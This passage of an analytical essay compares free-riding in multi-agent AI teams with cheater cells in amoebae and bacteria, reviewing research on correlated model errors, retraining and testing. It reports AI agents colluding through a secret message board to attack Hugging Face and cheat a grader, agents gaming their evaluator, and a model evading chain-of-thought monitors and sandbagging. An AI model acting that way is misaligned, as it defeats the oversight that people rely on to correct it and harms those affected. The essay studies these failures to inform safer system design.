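For the Llamas, an honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29 points and an adversarial one lowers it by 20, so adding an outsider helps on average unless the chance that it is adversarial exceeds about 59%. Using the share of harmful changes instead puts the break-even chance at about 98%, because an honest outsider lowers that share by 53.9 percentage points and an adversarial one raises it by only 0.9. That estimate is far too high because the share started at 89% and could hardly rise, as Nilayam and colleagues point out. The chance of adding an adversarial model is still well below 59% for an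 integrator who picks models from established developers, but it may not be in an open market.

The honest outsider was newer than Llama-3.1-70B and probably better at mathematics, so it may have helped the Llamas partly because its arguments were better, not only because it was a different model.

A bad member can also harm a team of copies. Among problems that every honest agent got right at first, the share that at least one of them ended up getting wrong rose from 14% to 31% when the researchers gave one of the three Llamas the adversarial prompt. Replacing one of the two honest Llamas with an honest gpt-oss-120b cut this to 6%, with the adversary still present. Part of that drop may reflect gpt-oss-120b's own reliability, because its answers count among the honest ones. With gpt-4.1, an adversarial copy barely changed the share on mathematics problems (from 8.7% to 9.1%) but raised it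 from 0.4% to 7.3% on science problems. An honest outsider reduced the losses on both.

An integrator relying on the biological analogy would expect the reverse, because in that analogy the danger comes from an unrelated newcomer. But the adversary in these panels is a saboteur rather than a free rider. A free rider in a debate would save effort by repeating whichever answer sounded best, and would have no reason to push a wrong one.

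### When people want the parts to disagree

Biologists judge a fruiting body by how many spores it produces, and anything that makes its cells cooperate counts as a success. An integrator also has to protect the customer's interests. The coding team has a reviewer so that someone will object to bad code. If the reviewer approves whatever the coders write, the team cooperates smoothly but bugs reach the customer.

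This can happen through collusion, or without any cooperation if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the coders. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help groups of agents work together but also help them scheme.

There is more evidence for the worry about blind spots. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' answers to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

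A judge can favour a related model without recognising it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. The judges in their study overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated those from their own company the most. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't give another model credit for the right answer.

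In a routed pool, such a bias would affect which models multiply. If the integrator used a judge model to set the scores, components that shared the judge's mistakes would get more work, and better components would get less. This is the closest that similarity comes to playing a role in reproduction in an ensemble. But the advantage would come from the judge, and the favoured components would not have to help one another.

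Goel and colleagues found that differences between models can also help in training. They trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model gained more when the two had started out making different mistakes. This link became much weaker but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

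### Different companies, similar mistakes

An integrator might therefore buy the coder from one company and the reviewer from another. Kim and colleagues tested how much independence this provides, using answers that other researchers had collected for two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models had each answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

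Shared wrong answers are a serious weakness for a reviewer that solves each problem itself and compares answers, because it detects an error only when the answers differ. When both models are wrong, random guessing would make their answers differ two thirds of the time. At the rate observed on Helm, they would differ only 40% of the time.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and strangers would often choose the same ones. Comparing pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies is more useful. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that same-company pairs matched only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added about 8 more. Using models from different companies therefore reduces the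 overlap, but most of it remains.

More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, which corrects for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and early checks suggested that an unusual architecture might not make a model much more independent.

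Shared training data is a plausible cause, since developers train on much of the same public text, but neither study measured how much data the models had in common. Both studies date from the first half of 2025 and rely on tests with fixed answer options or ratings. If the trend has continued, today's leading models overlap even more, but that is an extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues simulated how this overlap could affect hiring. Each employer used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been wrong for the job, in which case good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low can't count on the next employer's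 model to rank them higher.

### The Hugging Face incident

The other danger is that agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did when they joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they improvised a shared message board. If a group of near-identical agents is the AI counterpart of a body grown from one cell, it matters whether these agents ran on the same model.

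About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI-testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Of 1,196 records from agents that had used the message board, 1,074 came from the internal model.

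The agents cooperated extensively, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, dividing up the work and appointing coordinators. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. METR reports that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

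Some agents behaved a little like stalk cells. They volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn something. Certain agents acted as recruiters and looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. Hamilton's rule explains such a sacrifice in amoebae by relatedness, but it also includes the cost to the individual making the sacrifice, which here was often close to zero. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. Others believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway because of something they had already seen, and one recruiter used this argument to pressure an agent.

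The agents also had a common interest in finding a general way to fool the grader, and that interest didn't depend on running on the same model. A trick that one found would have worked for the rest.

Training may account for much of the helpfulness. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it trained the internal model for several abilities, including persistence and collaboration among agents. In a separate account, it says that it isolates agents in most training but lets them delegate work and communicate in some of it. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that this kind of training could explain why agents followed one another's requests, but METR did not investigate this. If the researcher is right, the agents were cooperating as OpenAI had trained them to, but in a setting where nobody wanted it.

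Uniformity may also have helped agents understand one another. They often seemed to understand messages so short that an outsider could make little sense of them. METR suggests that they could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This would help a group of agents collude, and mixing models might remove that advantage.

The incident can't show that differently trained models would cooperate less, because there was no mixed group to compare. The agents shared a model, but they also shared a type of task, instructions and a reason to cheat, any of which could help explain why they cooperated. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, so agents cooperated across models, although both models came from the same developer. METR also describes conflicts between copies of the same model.

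The investigation also had the problem of similar judges. The records were too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but couldn't rule it out. A model from another company would not have been reviewing its own copies, though it might still have missed some of the same things.

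## Can designers inspect and retrain the parts?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read what the agents had written, and OpenAI can retrain its models. Social amoebae can do much less about cheaters. They recognise relatives by proteins on the cell surface, but they cannot change what another cell does.

### What amoebae can check

*D. discoideum* amoebae recognise each other mainly through two of these proteins. TgrC1 is a signal, and TgrB1 is the receptor that detects it on another cell. Both vary so much between strains that *Hypermutable hotspot enables the rapid evolution of self/non-self recognition genes in Dictyostelium* likens such proteins to barcodes. Amoebae with matching proteins stick together as they gather, and they are usually close relatives.

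Kin recognition keeps some cheaters out. Jahan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an obligate cheater with incompatible proteins did not enter the final fruiting body. But the barrier is often temporary. Ho and Shaulsky found in *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* (2015) that cells with rare variants stay outside at first, then rejoin the group and form spores. Cheating has declined by that stage, which limits the damage.

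A match also doesn't show how a cell will behave. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) removed the receptor gene from some amoebae but left the signal gene in place. On their own, fewer than 3% of the mutant cells became spores. In an equal mixture with normal cells, the mutants produced more than seven times as many spores, while the normal cells produced 24% fewer and built most of the stalk.

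The researchers then repeated the experiment with two variants of the signal. The mutants cheated only the partners that shared their variant and so recognised them as kin.

The nearest equivalent in the coding team is the name of Coder B's developer. The integrator can use it to identify where the model came from, but a reputable developer can still produce a model that copies Coder A's work.

### The case for optimism

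Coder B's developer can read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. It can run the same tests on two versions and compare the results, and it can audit a new version before anyone uses it. If the developer finds unwanted behavior, it can change the weights through further training, and if the training goes wrong, it can restore an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

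In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay against a moratorium on AI research, Nora Belrose based an argument for optimism on designers' ability to inspect and retrain models. She wrote that making AI safe depends on a feedback loop in which people notice a problem, choose a correction and apply it. She argued that this loop works better for AI developers, whose models are "white boxes" they can read and rewrite in full, than for parents and pet owners, who can't see or edit most of what happens in a brain.

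To retrain a model, the developer chooses a score to improve. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to change each weight so that the score improves fastest, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in that direction. The two steps are repeated many times. Belrose argues that a model can hardly trick this process, because the calculation covers everything the model computes, including any secret plan. Gradient descent favours simple solutions, and a secret plan doesn't help the model earn better feedback, so training should tend to remove it.

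Belrose later developed the argument with Quintin Pope in the essay "AI is easy to control". They added that researchers can reset a model's memory after each experiment, which lets them repeat a test exactly and stops the model from adapting to it.

Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that people should stop arguing about whether models are white or black boxes. They should instead agree that developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, but that a satisfying explanation of why it wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work. Aircraft designers, by contrast, can usually explain quickly why their plane pitches to the left. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* is more pessimistic. It argues that researchers who understood models better would also see how to make them more capable, so safety work could keep falling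 behind unless work on capabilities stopped.

Developers can retrain a model without explaining its behavior, as long as they can score it. This helps the optimists in general, but free-riding is a harder case for them. Belrose expects training to remove a secret plan because the plan doesn't improve the model's feedback. But if the developer rewards finished tasks, copying Coder A's work does improve Coder B's feedback. Gradient descent would then strengthen the habit, and full access to the weights would help only once the developer could score copied work differently from original work.

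Byrnes also points out that the argument assumes future systems will learn roughly as language models do now. If Coder B updated its own weights as it worked, it would be a slightly different model after every job, and its developer's test results would start to go out of date immediately.

### Retraining against ten known failures

Retraining can do a lot when there is a suitable score, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each one, they picked a small open-weight model and had AI agents search for a way to train the problem out of it.

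Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and send the result to a separate evaluator. For each test, the evaluator calculated

gap closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. That mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one test, so the agents couldn't succeed by raising one score and neglecting another. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

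For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures where the researchers could compare the agents with 28 human safety researchers, the agents' best method always beat the best human idea. That comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts and the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

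The agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs of the full system on sycophancy, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The training was brief, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

None of the ten failures concerns how a model treats other models, so the study doesn't show that developers can train away free-riding. Chen and colleagues say their agents have no target when a failure has no test. They also found that training against a single test didn't improve behavior generally, so Coder B's developer would need several tests. These don't look especially hard to build. A tester could leave another model's finished file in a shared folder and check whether Coder B copies it, then do the same with research notes or test results.

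### What an integrator can reach

Chen and colleagues retrained open-weight models and one closed model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 held by its developer, Anthropic. The checkpoint had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. An outside customer who found a problem in Opus 4.8 could not have run that experiment.

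The coding team's integrator is usually such a customer. It sends requests to each developer's model through an interface and gets answers back. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that people with a full model have far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. The essay is about power in society, but the same difference in access determines who can repair a component.

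| What someone might want to do with Coder B | Its developer | Integrator using an interface | Integrator using open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read its activations | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Compare two versions | Inside and out | By their answers, if both are available | Inside and out |
| Change its weights | Yes | Usually not, or only through a service the developer offers | Yes |
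| Go back to an earlier version | Yes, if it kept a copy | Only if the developer still offers it | Yes, if it kept a copy |
| Replace it with another model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The designer's advantage over an amoeba is greatest for a company that builds a team from copies of its own model, and smallest for an integrator who mixes closed models from five companies. The cheater-cell argument is a warning about mixed systems like the integrator's. A developer's ability to retrain a model doesn't protect the integrator unless the developer knows about the problem and has a reason to fix it.

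Access to the weights matters less for free-riding than for some other dangers, though, because whoever runs the team can see free-riding happen. Without reading Coder B's activations, the integrator can see that Coder B's file appeared two minutes after Coder A's and differs only in its variable names. It can also give the coders separate folders, so that Coder B has nothing to copy. Amoebae have no outside party that controls what passes between members of the group.

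*Giving AIs safe motivations* discusses a broader version of this approach, called open agency, in which people build more transparent systems out of opaque components. In the coding team, the integrator might require a written plan before any code and keep a log of every change. That would make the team's work easier to follow even if each model remained opaque.

An integrator that catches Coder B copying can replace it. Unlike an amoeba, the integrator can base that decision on what Coder B did rather than where it came from. But it can't tell from the outside whether the replacement has no tendency to copy or just hasn't had an opportunity yet. It also can't control what the developer does next. If the developer updates the model, the integrator's test results may be for a version that is no longer running.

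### A better-behaved model that is harder to read

Even a developer with full access may have trouble seeing what a model is doing. Developers and outside investigators often rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recalls that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this method valuable but "fragile".

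GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports that description. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often. But Astra is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

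OpenAI tested how far this could go by instructing Astra to evade its monitors. When Astra deliberately underperformed on a test, the monitors failed to detect it, and they also sometimes failed on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and takes this as a sign that the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

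OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests that ask the model to hide something, and a model that does so on request won't necessarily do so unprompted. The general decline in readability doesn't seem to depend on these tests, however. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's official description, which also reports lower results on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

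The two trends are hard to interpret separately. If the monitor that counted the flags relied on Astra's chain of thought, part of the fall in flags could reflect Astra writing less about its misbehaviour. There is good reason to think much of the fall is real, because it was large and OpenAI reports improvements in several other tests of conduct. But a developer can't measure exactly how much is real if the chain of thought its monitor reads is also changing. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought.

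Design choices can make a model's reasoning even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern over looped Transformers, which can do more of their work without writing anything down, by passing data repeatedly through the same internal layers. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

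Without such a standard, an integrator who buys models from five developers gets chains of thought that vary in readability and can't control how readable any of them are. The same free-riding habit might show in one model's chain of thought but not in another's.

### What tests of behaviour miss

When people can't read a model's reasoning reliably, they have to judge the model by what it does. Müller and colleagues call this "phenotypic" evaluation, by analogy with judging an animal by its appearance and behaviour rather than its genes. They argue that it will become unavoidable as AI systems grow more complex, and that it limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

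Suppose Coder B wipes a customer's database in one project out of 10,000. An integrator who tested it on 1,000 projects would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure is rarer than one in 10,000, the integrator would need to test about 30,000 projects without a failure. If the integrator deployed 300 teams that each finished 100 projects a day, they would complete that many on the first day, and about three customers would lose their data. The biologists who searched wild fruiting bodies for obligate cheaters faced the same sampling problem on a smaller scale.

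Müller and colleagues' argument is right about rare disasters but much weaker for free-riding. A habit spreads through a routed pool only if it raises a component's score, and Coder B's score rises only on the projects where it copies. In the router example, a Coder B that copied on every project needed five rounds to get half of the work. If it copied on one project in 10,000, reaching half would take more than 40,000 rounds. Free-riding that spreads quickly must therefore happen often enough for ordinary tests to find it.

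This assumes that Coder B behaves the same way in tests as at work. A model that recognises a test might do its own work there and go back to copying afterwards, in which case more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Because of this possibility, in their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being evaluated.

The people and programs that interpret the tests can also be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what could happen if AI agents did most of the research on making AI safe. It concentrates on the possibility that the results look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the human reviewers notice. People would then release an unsafe model believing they had fixed it. The agents might also sabotage the work, or they might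 fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know about the failure.

Fixed tests reduce this risk because agents can't raise their scores through persuasion. But Chen and colleagues still had to check their agents for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some of the others built training data that imitated the test, or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Of the cheating attempts, only the lucky resubmissions reached the top three, and the researchers did not report any of the cheating methods among their findings.

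Those 39 are the cases the checks caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the same model reviewed their proposals and later confirmed the suspected cheating. Since similar models tend to make similar mistakes, the reviewer may have overlooked some of the same things as the agents. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### When correction teaches concealment

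Retraining can have side effects. Chen and colleagues warn that a method that reduces one kind of misbehaviour can make another worse, so they had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once when it retrained the Opus checkpoint. For a team of models, an obvious risk is that training against copying would also discourage legitimate reuse. The automated researchers were supposed to read one another's results and build on one another's code, and one that never did so would clearly be a poor colleague. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the researchers shared their work, the share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%, though each figure comes from a single run.

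A more serious side effect is concealment, which Baker and colleagues saw when they penalised models for misbehaviour in their written reasoning. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, similarly argue that any attempt to control evolving AI that isn't completely successful will select for the ability to get around it, just as widespread use of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and lets resistant ones spread.

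To illustrate how this could work with free riders, suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a coding model. In this invented example, 900 do their own work, 90 copy openly and 10 copy in a way that is hard to detect. The developer's detector flags 90% of the open copiers, 10% of the hidden ones and none of the honest versions. The developer discards every version it flags.

| | Honest | Open copiers | Hidden copiers | Copiers as a share of all versions | Hidden copiers as a share of all copiers |
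|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| After one screening | 900 | 9 | 9 | 2% | 50% |
| After two screenings | 900 | About 1 | About 8 | 1% | 90% |

The screening removes nine tenths of the free riders and leaves mostly the kind the detector is bad at finding. A developer who looked only at the detector's results would think the problem had almost disappeared.

However, the comparison with antibiotics implies more than this example shows. Resistant bacteria become a threat because they multiply once their competitors are dead. Here, the honest versions survive the screening too, and they outnumber the hidden copiers by about 100 to 1. If the developer made more copies of every surviving version at the same rate, the hidden copiers would stay at about 1%. Their share would grow only if copying also earned them a better score, as it does for Coder B when the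 router charges for computing time. Training, unlike screening, can add hidden copiers, because gradient descent can turn an open copier into a hidden one.

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics for AI systems that reproduce in the wild, though he expects the outcome to resemble the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He is more confident about systems that developers still control, because developers retrain deceptive models before the next release. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given companies strong incentives to make models safer, and that newer models do better on safety tests.

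Astra fits Boudry's account in that OpenAI worked on the model's conduct and it improved. The model's chain of thought also became less revealing, as one would expect if developers were selecting for concealment. But OpenAI's overview doesn't identify the cause of that change, so Astra isn't evidence that retraining taught a model to hide its misbehaviour.

Better scores on safety tests alone can't settle the disagreement, because they would rise whether models misbehaved less or hid it better. Developers can partly distinguish the two by keeping some checks out of the training. Chen and colleagues withheld one test for each failure from their agents, then ran open-ended audits that they hadn't used to choose the methods. Most of the improvements held up, which suggests that the small models had changed their behaviour rather than just learning to pass the tests.

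## Which lessons from cheater cells still apply to multi-agent AI safety?

A developer can't determine how Coder B will behave in a team by testing it alone. Biologists have the same difficulty with microbes. Their work on cheaters suggests that integrators should test components in the mixtures they will work in, tie cooperation to something each component needs, restart from a known copy, expect partners to resist exploitation, and not assume that a component that contributes little is cheating.

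Some of this advice relies on Darwinian selection, which doesn't act on a coding team with fixed members. Advice about what happens within a single group could still apply to such a team.

### Test components together as well as alone

A cheater can look normal until it is mixed with others. *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Khare and Shaulsky, 2010) describes an amoeba mutant that lacks a working copy of the gene chtC. On its own, the mutant builds normal-looking fruiting bodies with the usual number of spores. When it is mixed with normal cells, they supply more than their share of the stalk and the mutant produces more than its share of the spores.

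Solo performance can be a poor guide even among healthy wild strains. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, took nine strains of *M. xanthus* from widely separated places and starved them in all 36 possible pairs, half of each. For each strain in a pair, they calculated a mixing effect:

mixing effect = log(share of its cells that become spores in the mixture/share that become spores alone)

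A value of zero means the partner makes no difference. The average was −1.85, roughly a seventyfold drop in spores. In 20 of the pairs, both strains did worse together than alone. In the other 16, one strain appeared to do better while its partner did worse, the pattern expected from exploitation. Fiegna and Velicer retested two of these pairs and confirmed the gain. How well two strains did alone explained only about 1% of the variation in how they did against each other.

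These effects appeared within one round of starvation, so they don't depend on selection. Similar effects occur in AI systems. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of systems in which several language-model agents interact. In some of these works, harmless pieces of a prompt became harmful once agents combined them. In others, truthful reports led a group to a false belief, or honest agents passed an attacker's text along until it reached an agent with access to a powerful tool.

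AI researchers already test groups of agents, but they often don't test a single agent for comparison. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that mainly evaluated security. Twenty-one of these studied failures that a single agent could also have had, but only six of the 21 also tested a single agent. The results of the other 15 don't show whether working in a group caused the failure, made it worse or had no effect. Some failures, such as collusion, can't occur with only one agent. For those, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group and changing how its members are connected, which 12 of 36 relevant works did.

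The survey is mostly about attacks, and it omits routers and ensembles that act as a single participant. But an integrator could use the same comparison to look for free-riding. Suppose two coders each finish 20 tasks a day when working alone, but when they work as a team, Coder A gets credit for 20 in the log and Coder B for 30. Coder A's mixing effect is zero and Coder B's is +0.18, so the integrator should find out where Coder B's extra tasks come from. If both coders had dropped to 15, a problem such as incompatible date formats would be more likely than free-riding.

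Cheating can also depend on the starting mixture and on what the bacteria ate beforehand. Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, found that a mutant with a signalling defect cheats only if the mixture starts with enough normal cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* suggests that bacteria may cheat less after feeding on poor prey. If so, standard laboratory tests, which follow rich feeding, could overstate cheating in the wild.

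Even a test with the right mixture can miss a harm if it measures the wrong thing. *Shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* reports an experiment that mixed an obligate cheater with its normal ancestor in proportions from 0 to 100%. Each additional 10% of cheaters shortened the stalk by about 0.13 mm, from around 1.6 mm with no cheaters. Counting spores would not reveal this. The shorter stalks probably matter in the wild, since an earlier experiment found that fruit flies spread fewer spores from flattened fruiting bodies.

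The stalks shrank from the start as the proportion of cheaters rose, which suggests that the cheaters withheld their own share of stalk cells and their partners did not replace it. A normal fruiting body needs about 20% of its cells for the stalk, so if the cheaters had forced their partners to supply all of them, stalks would have stayed at full length until cheaters made up about 80% of the mixture. An integrator could vary the number of Coder Bs in the same way to see whether the other models make up for the missing work. It should also check outcomes other than whether customers accept the program, such as how often the code breaks later.

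Nobody can test every mixture of models, since twenty candidates form 190 pairs and 15,504 possible teams of five. Testing only pairs might be enough if models ranked as consistently as Fiegna and Velicer's strains did. In 83 of the 84 possible trios, if one strain beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third. But there is no evidence yet that models rank this consistently, so it is safest to test the exact team the integrator plans to use, which is worth doing for any ensemble today.

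### Tie cooperation to something the component needs

The amoeba gene dimA suggests a way to keep cheaters from benefiting. During development, a chemical signal called DIF-1 causes some cells to become stalk. Cells without a working dimA gene can't respond to the signal, which should let them cheat by avoiding the stalk. They do move to the part of the slug where spores form, but few of them become spores.

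Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, explained how cooperation can persist through pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. Losing the gene dimA lets a cell avoid becoming stalk but also makes it less able to become a spore, for reasons that remain unknown. A cell therefore can't lose the gene's cooperative effect without also losing the personal benefit.

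Such a link may hold in one environment but not another. Jahan and colleagues describe mutant amoebae that lack a protein that helps cells stick together. On laboratory agar these mutants cheat, perhaps because they slide towards the back of the slug, where spores form. On soil they stick so poorly that they don't get into the group.

Biologists disagree about how long these links last. Suppose cooperating reduces a cell's offspring by 10%, and losing the linked personal trait would reduce them by 30%. A mutant that loses both has fewer offspring than a cooperator, but a mutant that loses only the cooperation avoids the 10% reduction and keeps the personal trait. Dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018) argue in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* that such mutations will eventually occur, after which cheaters can spread.

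In *Pleiotropy and the low cost of individual traits promote cooperation*, Mitri and Foster address this problem using a bacterium that releases an enzyme to digest proteins. They compared normal cells with two mutants, one lacking the whole control circuit behind the enzyme and one lacking only the enzyme's gene. They argue that a single cooperative trait may be so small a burden that a mutant gains hardly anything by dropping it. *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* found in simulations that strong links between traits could preserve cooperation when mutations were frequent. Jahan and colleagues add that ageing may result partly from genes that help early in life and do harm later. If mutations could always separate linked effects, evolution should have removed the harm.

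The closest AI counterpart to dimA would be something in Coder B's weights that it needed both to do its share and to program well. Any training that taught it to free-ride would also make it a worse programmer. Nobody seems to have found such a link. Chen and colleagues' work on retraining suggests that conduct and ability can be separated fairly easily, because their agents reduced misbehaviour without making the models clearly less capable. Training that made conduct worse might be just as selective, although they didn't test this.

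To test whether free-riding is linked to programming ability, a developer could train a copy of Coder B to free-ride and then give it programming tasks to do alone. If its solo work got worse, the developer could train it to program well again and see whether it still free-rode. If it did, the two traits would be separable, as dos Santos and colleagues expect linked traits in microbes to be.

An integrator could also create a link outside the weights, for example by refusing to run tests on Coder B's files until Coder B had submitted a plan and a record of its edits. Some security proposals work similarly. Agentic JWT, which Yang and colleagues mention, ties an agent's permissions to what the user asked for and to the steps of the workflow. But Coder B might get around such a rule by faking the record, whereas an amoeba can't fake a working gene.

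The biological version of this advice depends on selection, because the dimA mutant is harmless only if its failure to make spores keeps it rare. Coder B faces no comparable loss in a fixed team. An outside rule can still make free-riding easier to notice, but a link inside the weights is only an idea to investigate.

### Restart from a known copy

A single-cell bottleneck limits cheaters by making each new body start out genetically uniform, but bottlenecks may have evolved for other reasons. Levin, Brock and colleagues (2015) note in *Concurrent coevolution of intra-organismal cheaters and resisters* that a bottleneck may help remove harmful mutations, or that complex bodies may need one to develop.

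An integrator can imitate a bottleneck by regularly restoring each component to a saved version. The coding team needs five saved versions, one for each model. A deployed model's weights usually stay the same, so restoring it mainly resets prompts, memories and shared notes. If Coder A has learned a bad shortcut from Coder B's notes, resetting the notes and both coders' memories removes the habit.

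Suppose each of the five components has a 1% chance per week of picking up a bad habit from its notes. After 20 weeks without a restart, there is a 63% chance that at least one has picked one up. If the integrator restarts everything weekly, the chance in any given week is about 5%. This benefit doesn't depend on selection, because the restart removes bad habits whether or not they were spreading.

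A restart works only if it reaches everything the habit has affected. Yang and colleagues stress that containing an attack is different from recovering from it. Once an attack has changed memories, files, passwords or permissions, or caused an agent to start new agents, removing its source doesn't undo the changes. Someone has to trace and repair them, withdraw any permissions that were passed on, and check that the system is safe again. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

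Restarting a model can't fix a fault in its saved version. If training made Coder B copy other models' work, it will still copy after every restart. A bottleneck works better here because it leaves an obligate cheater's offspring with no one to exploit, but Coder B restarts beside Coder A and can keep copying. To get the same effect, the integrator would have to test teams made entirely of Coder Bs and stop using the model when they failed.

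A restart can also erase something useful. The *Myxococcus* cheater mutated back into a cooperator as its population was crashing, and Jahan and colleagues report that the researchers named the new strain "phoenix". Restoring the original mixture then would have destroyed the strain that rescued the population. Similarly, wiping a team's notes can destroy good solutions along with bad habits. Restarting still makes sense for any ensemble with a memory if the integrator first tests the saved version and keeps a copy of the notes.

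### Expect partners to resist, but don't count on it

When cheaters are common, selection can favour cooperators that are harder to exploit. Levin and colleagues looked for such resistance in four of the amoeba lines that Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues had evolved under thorough mixing. At least half the clones in each line could no longer fruit. Levin's team mixed these non-fruiting cells with the line's ancestor, and separately with cells from the same line that could still fruit. Each mixture began with 25% non-fruiting cells.

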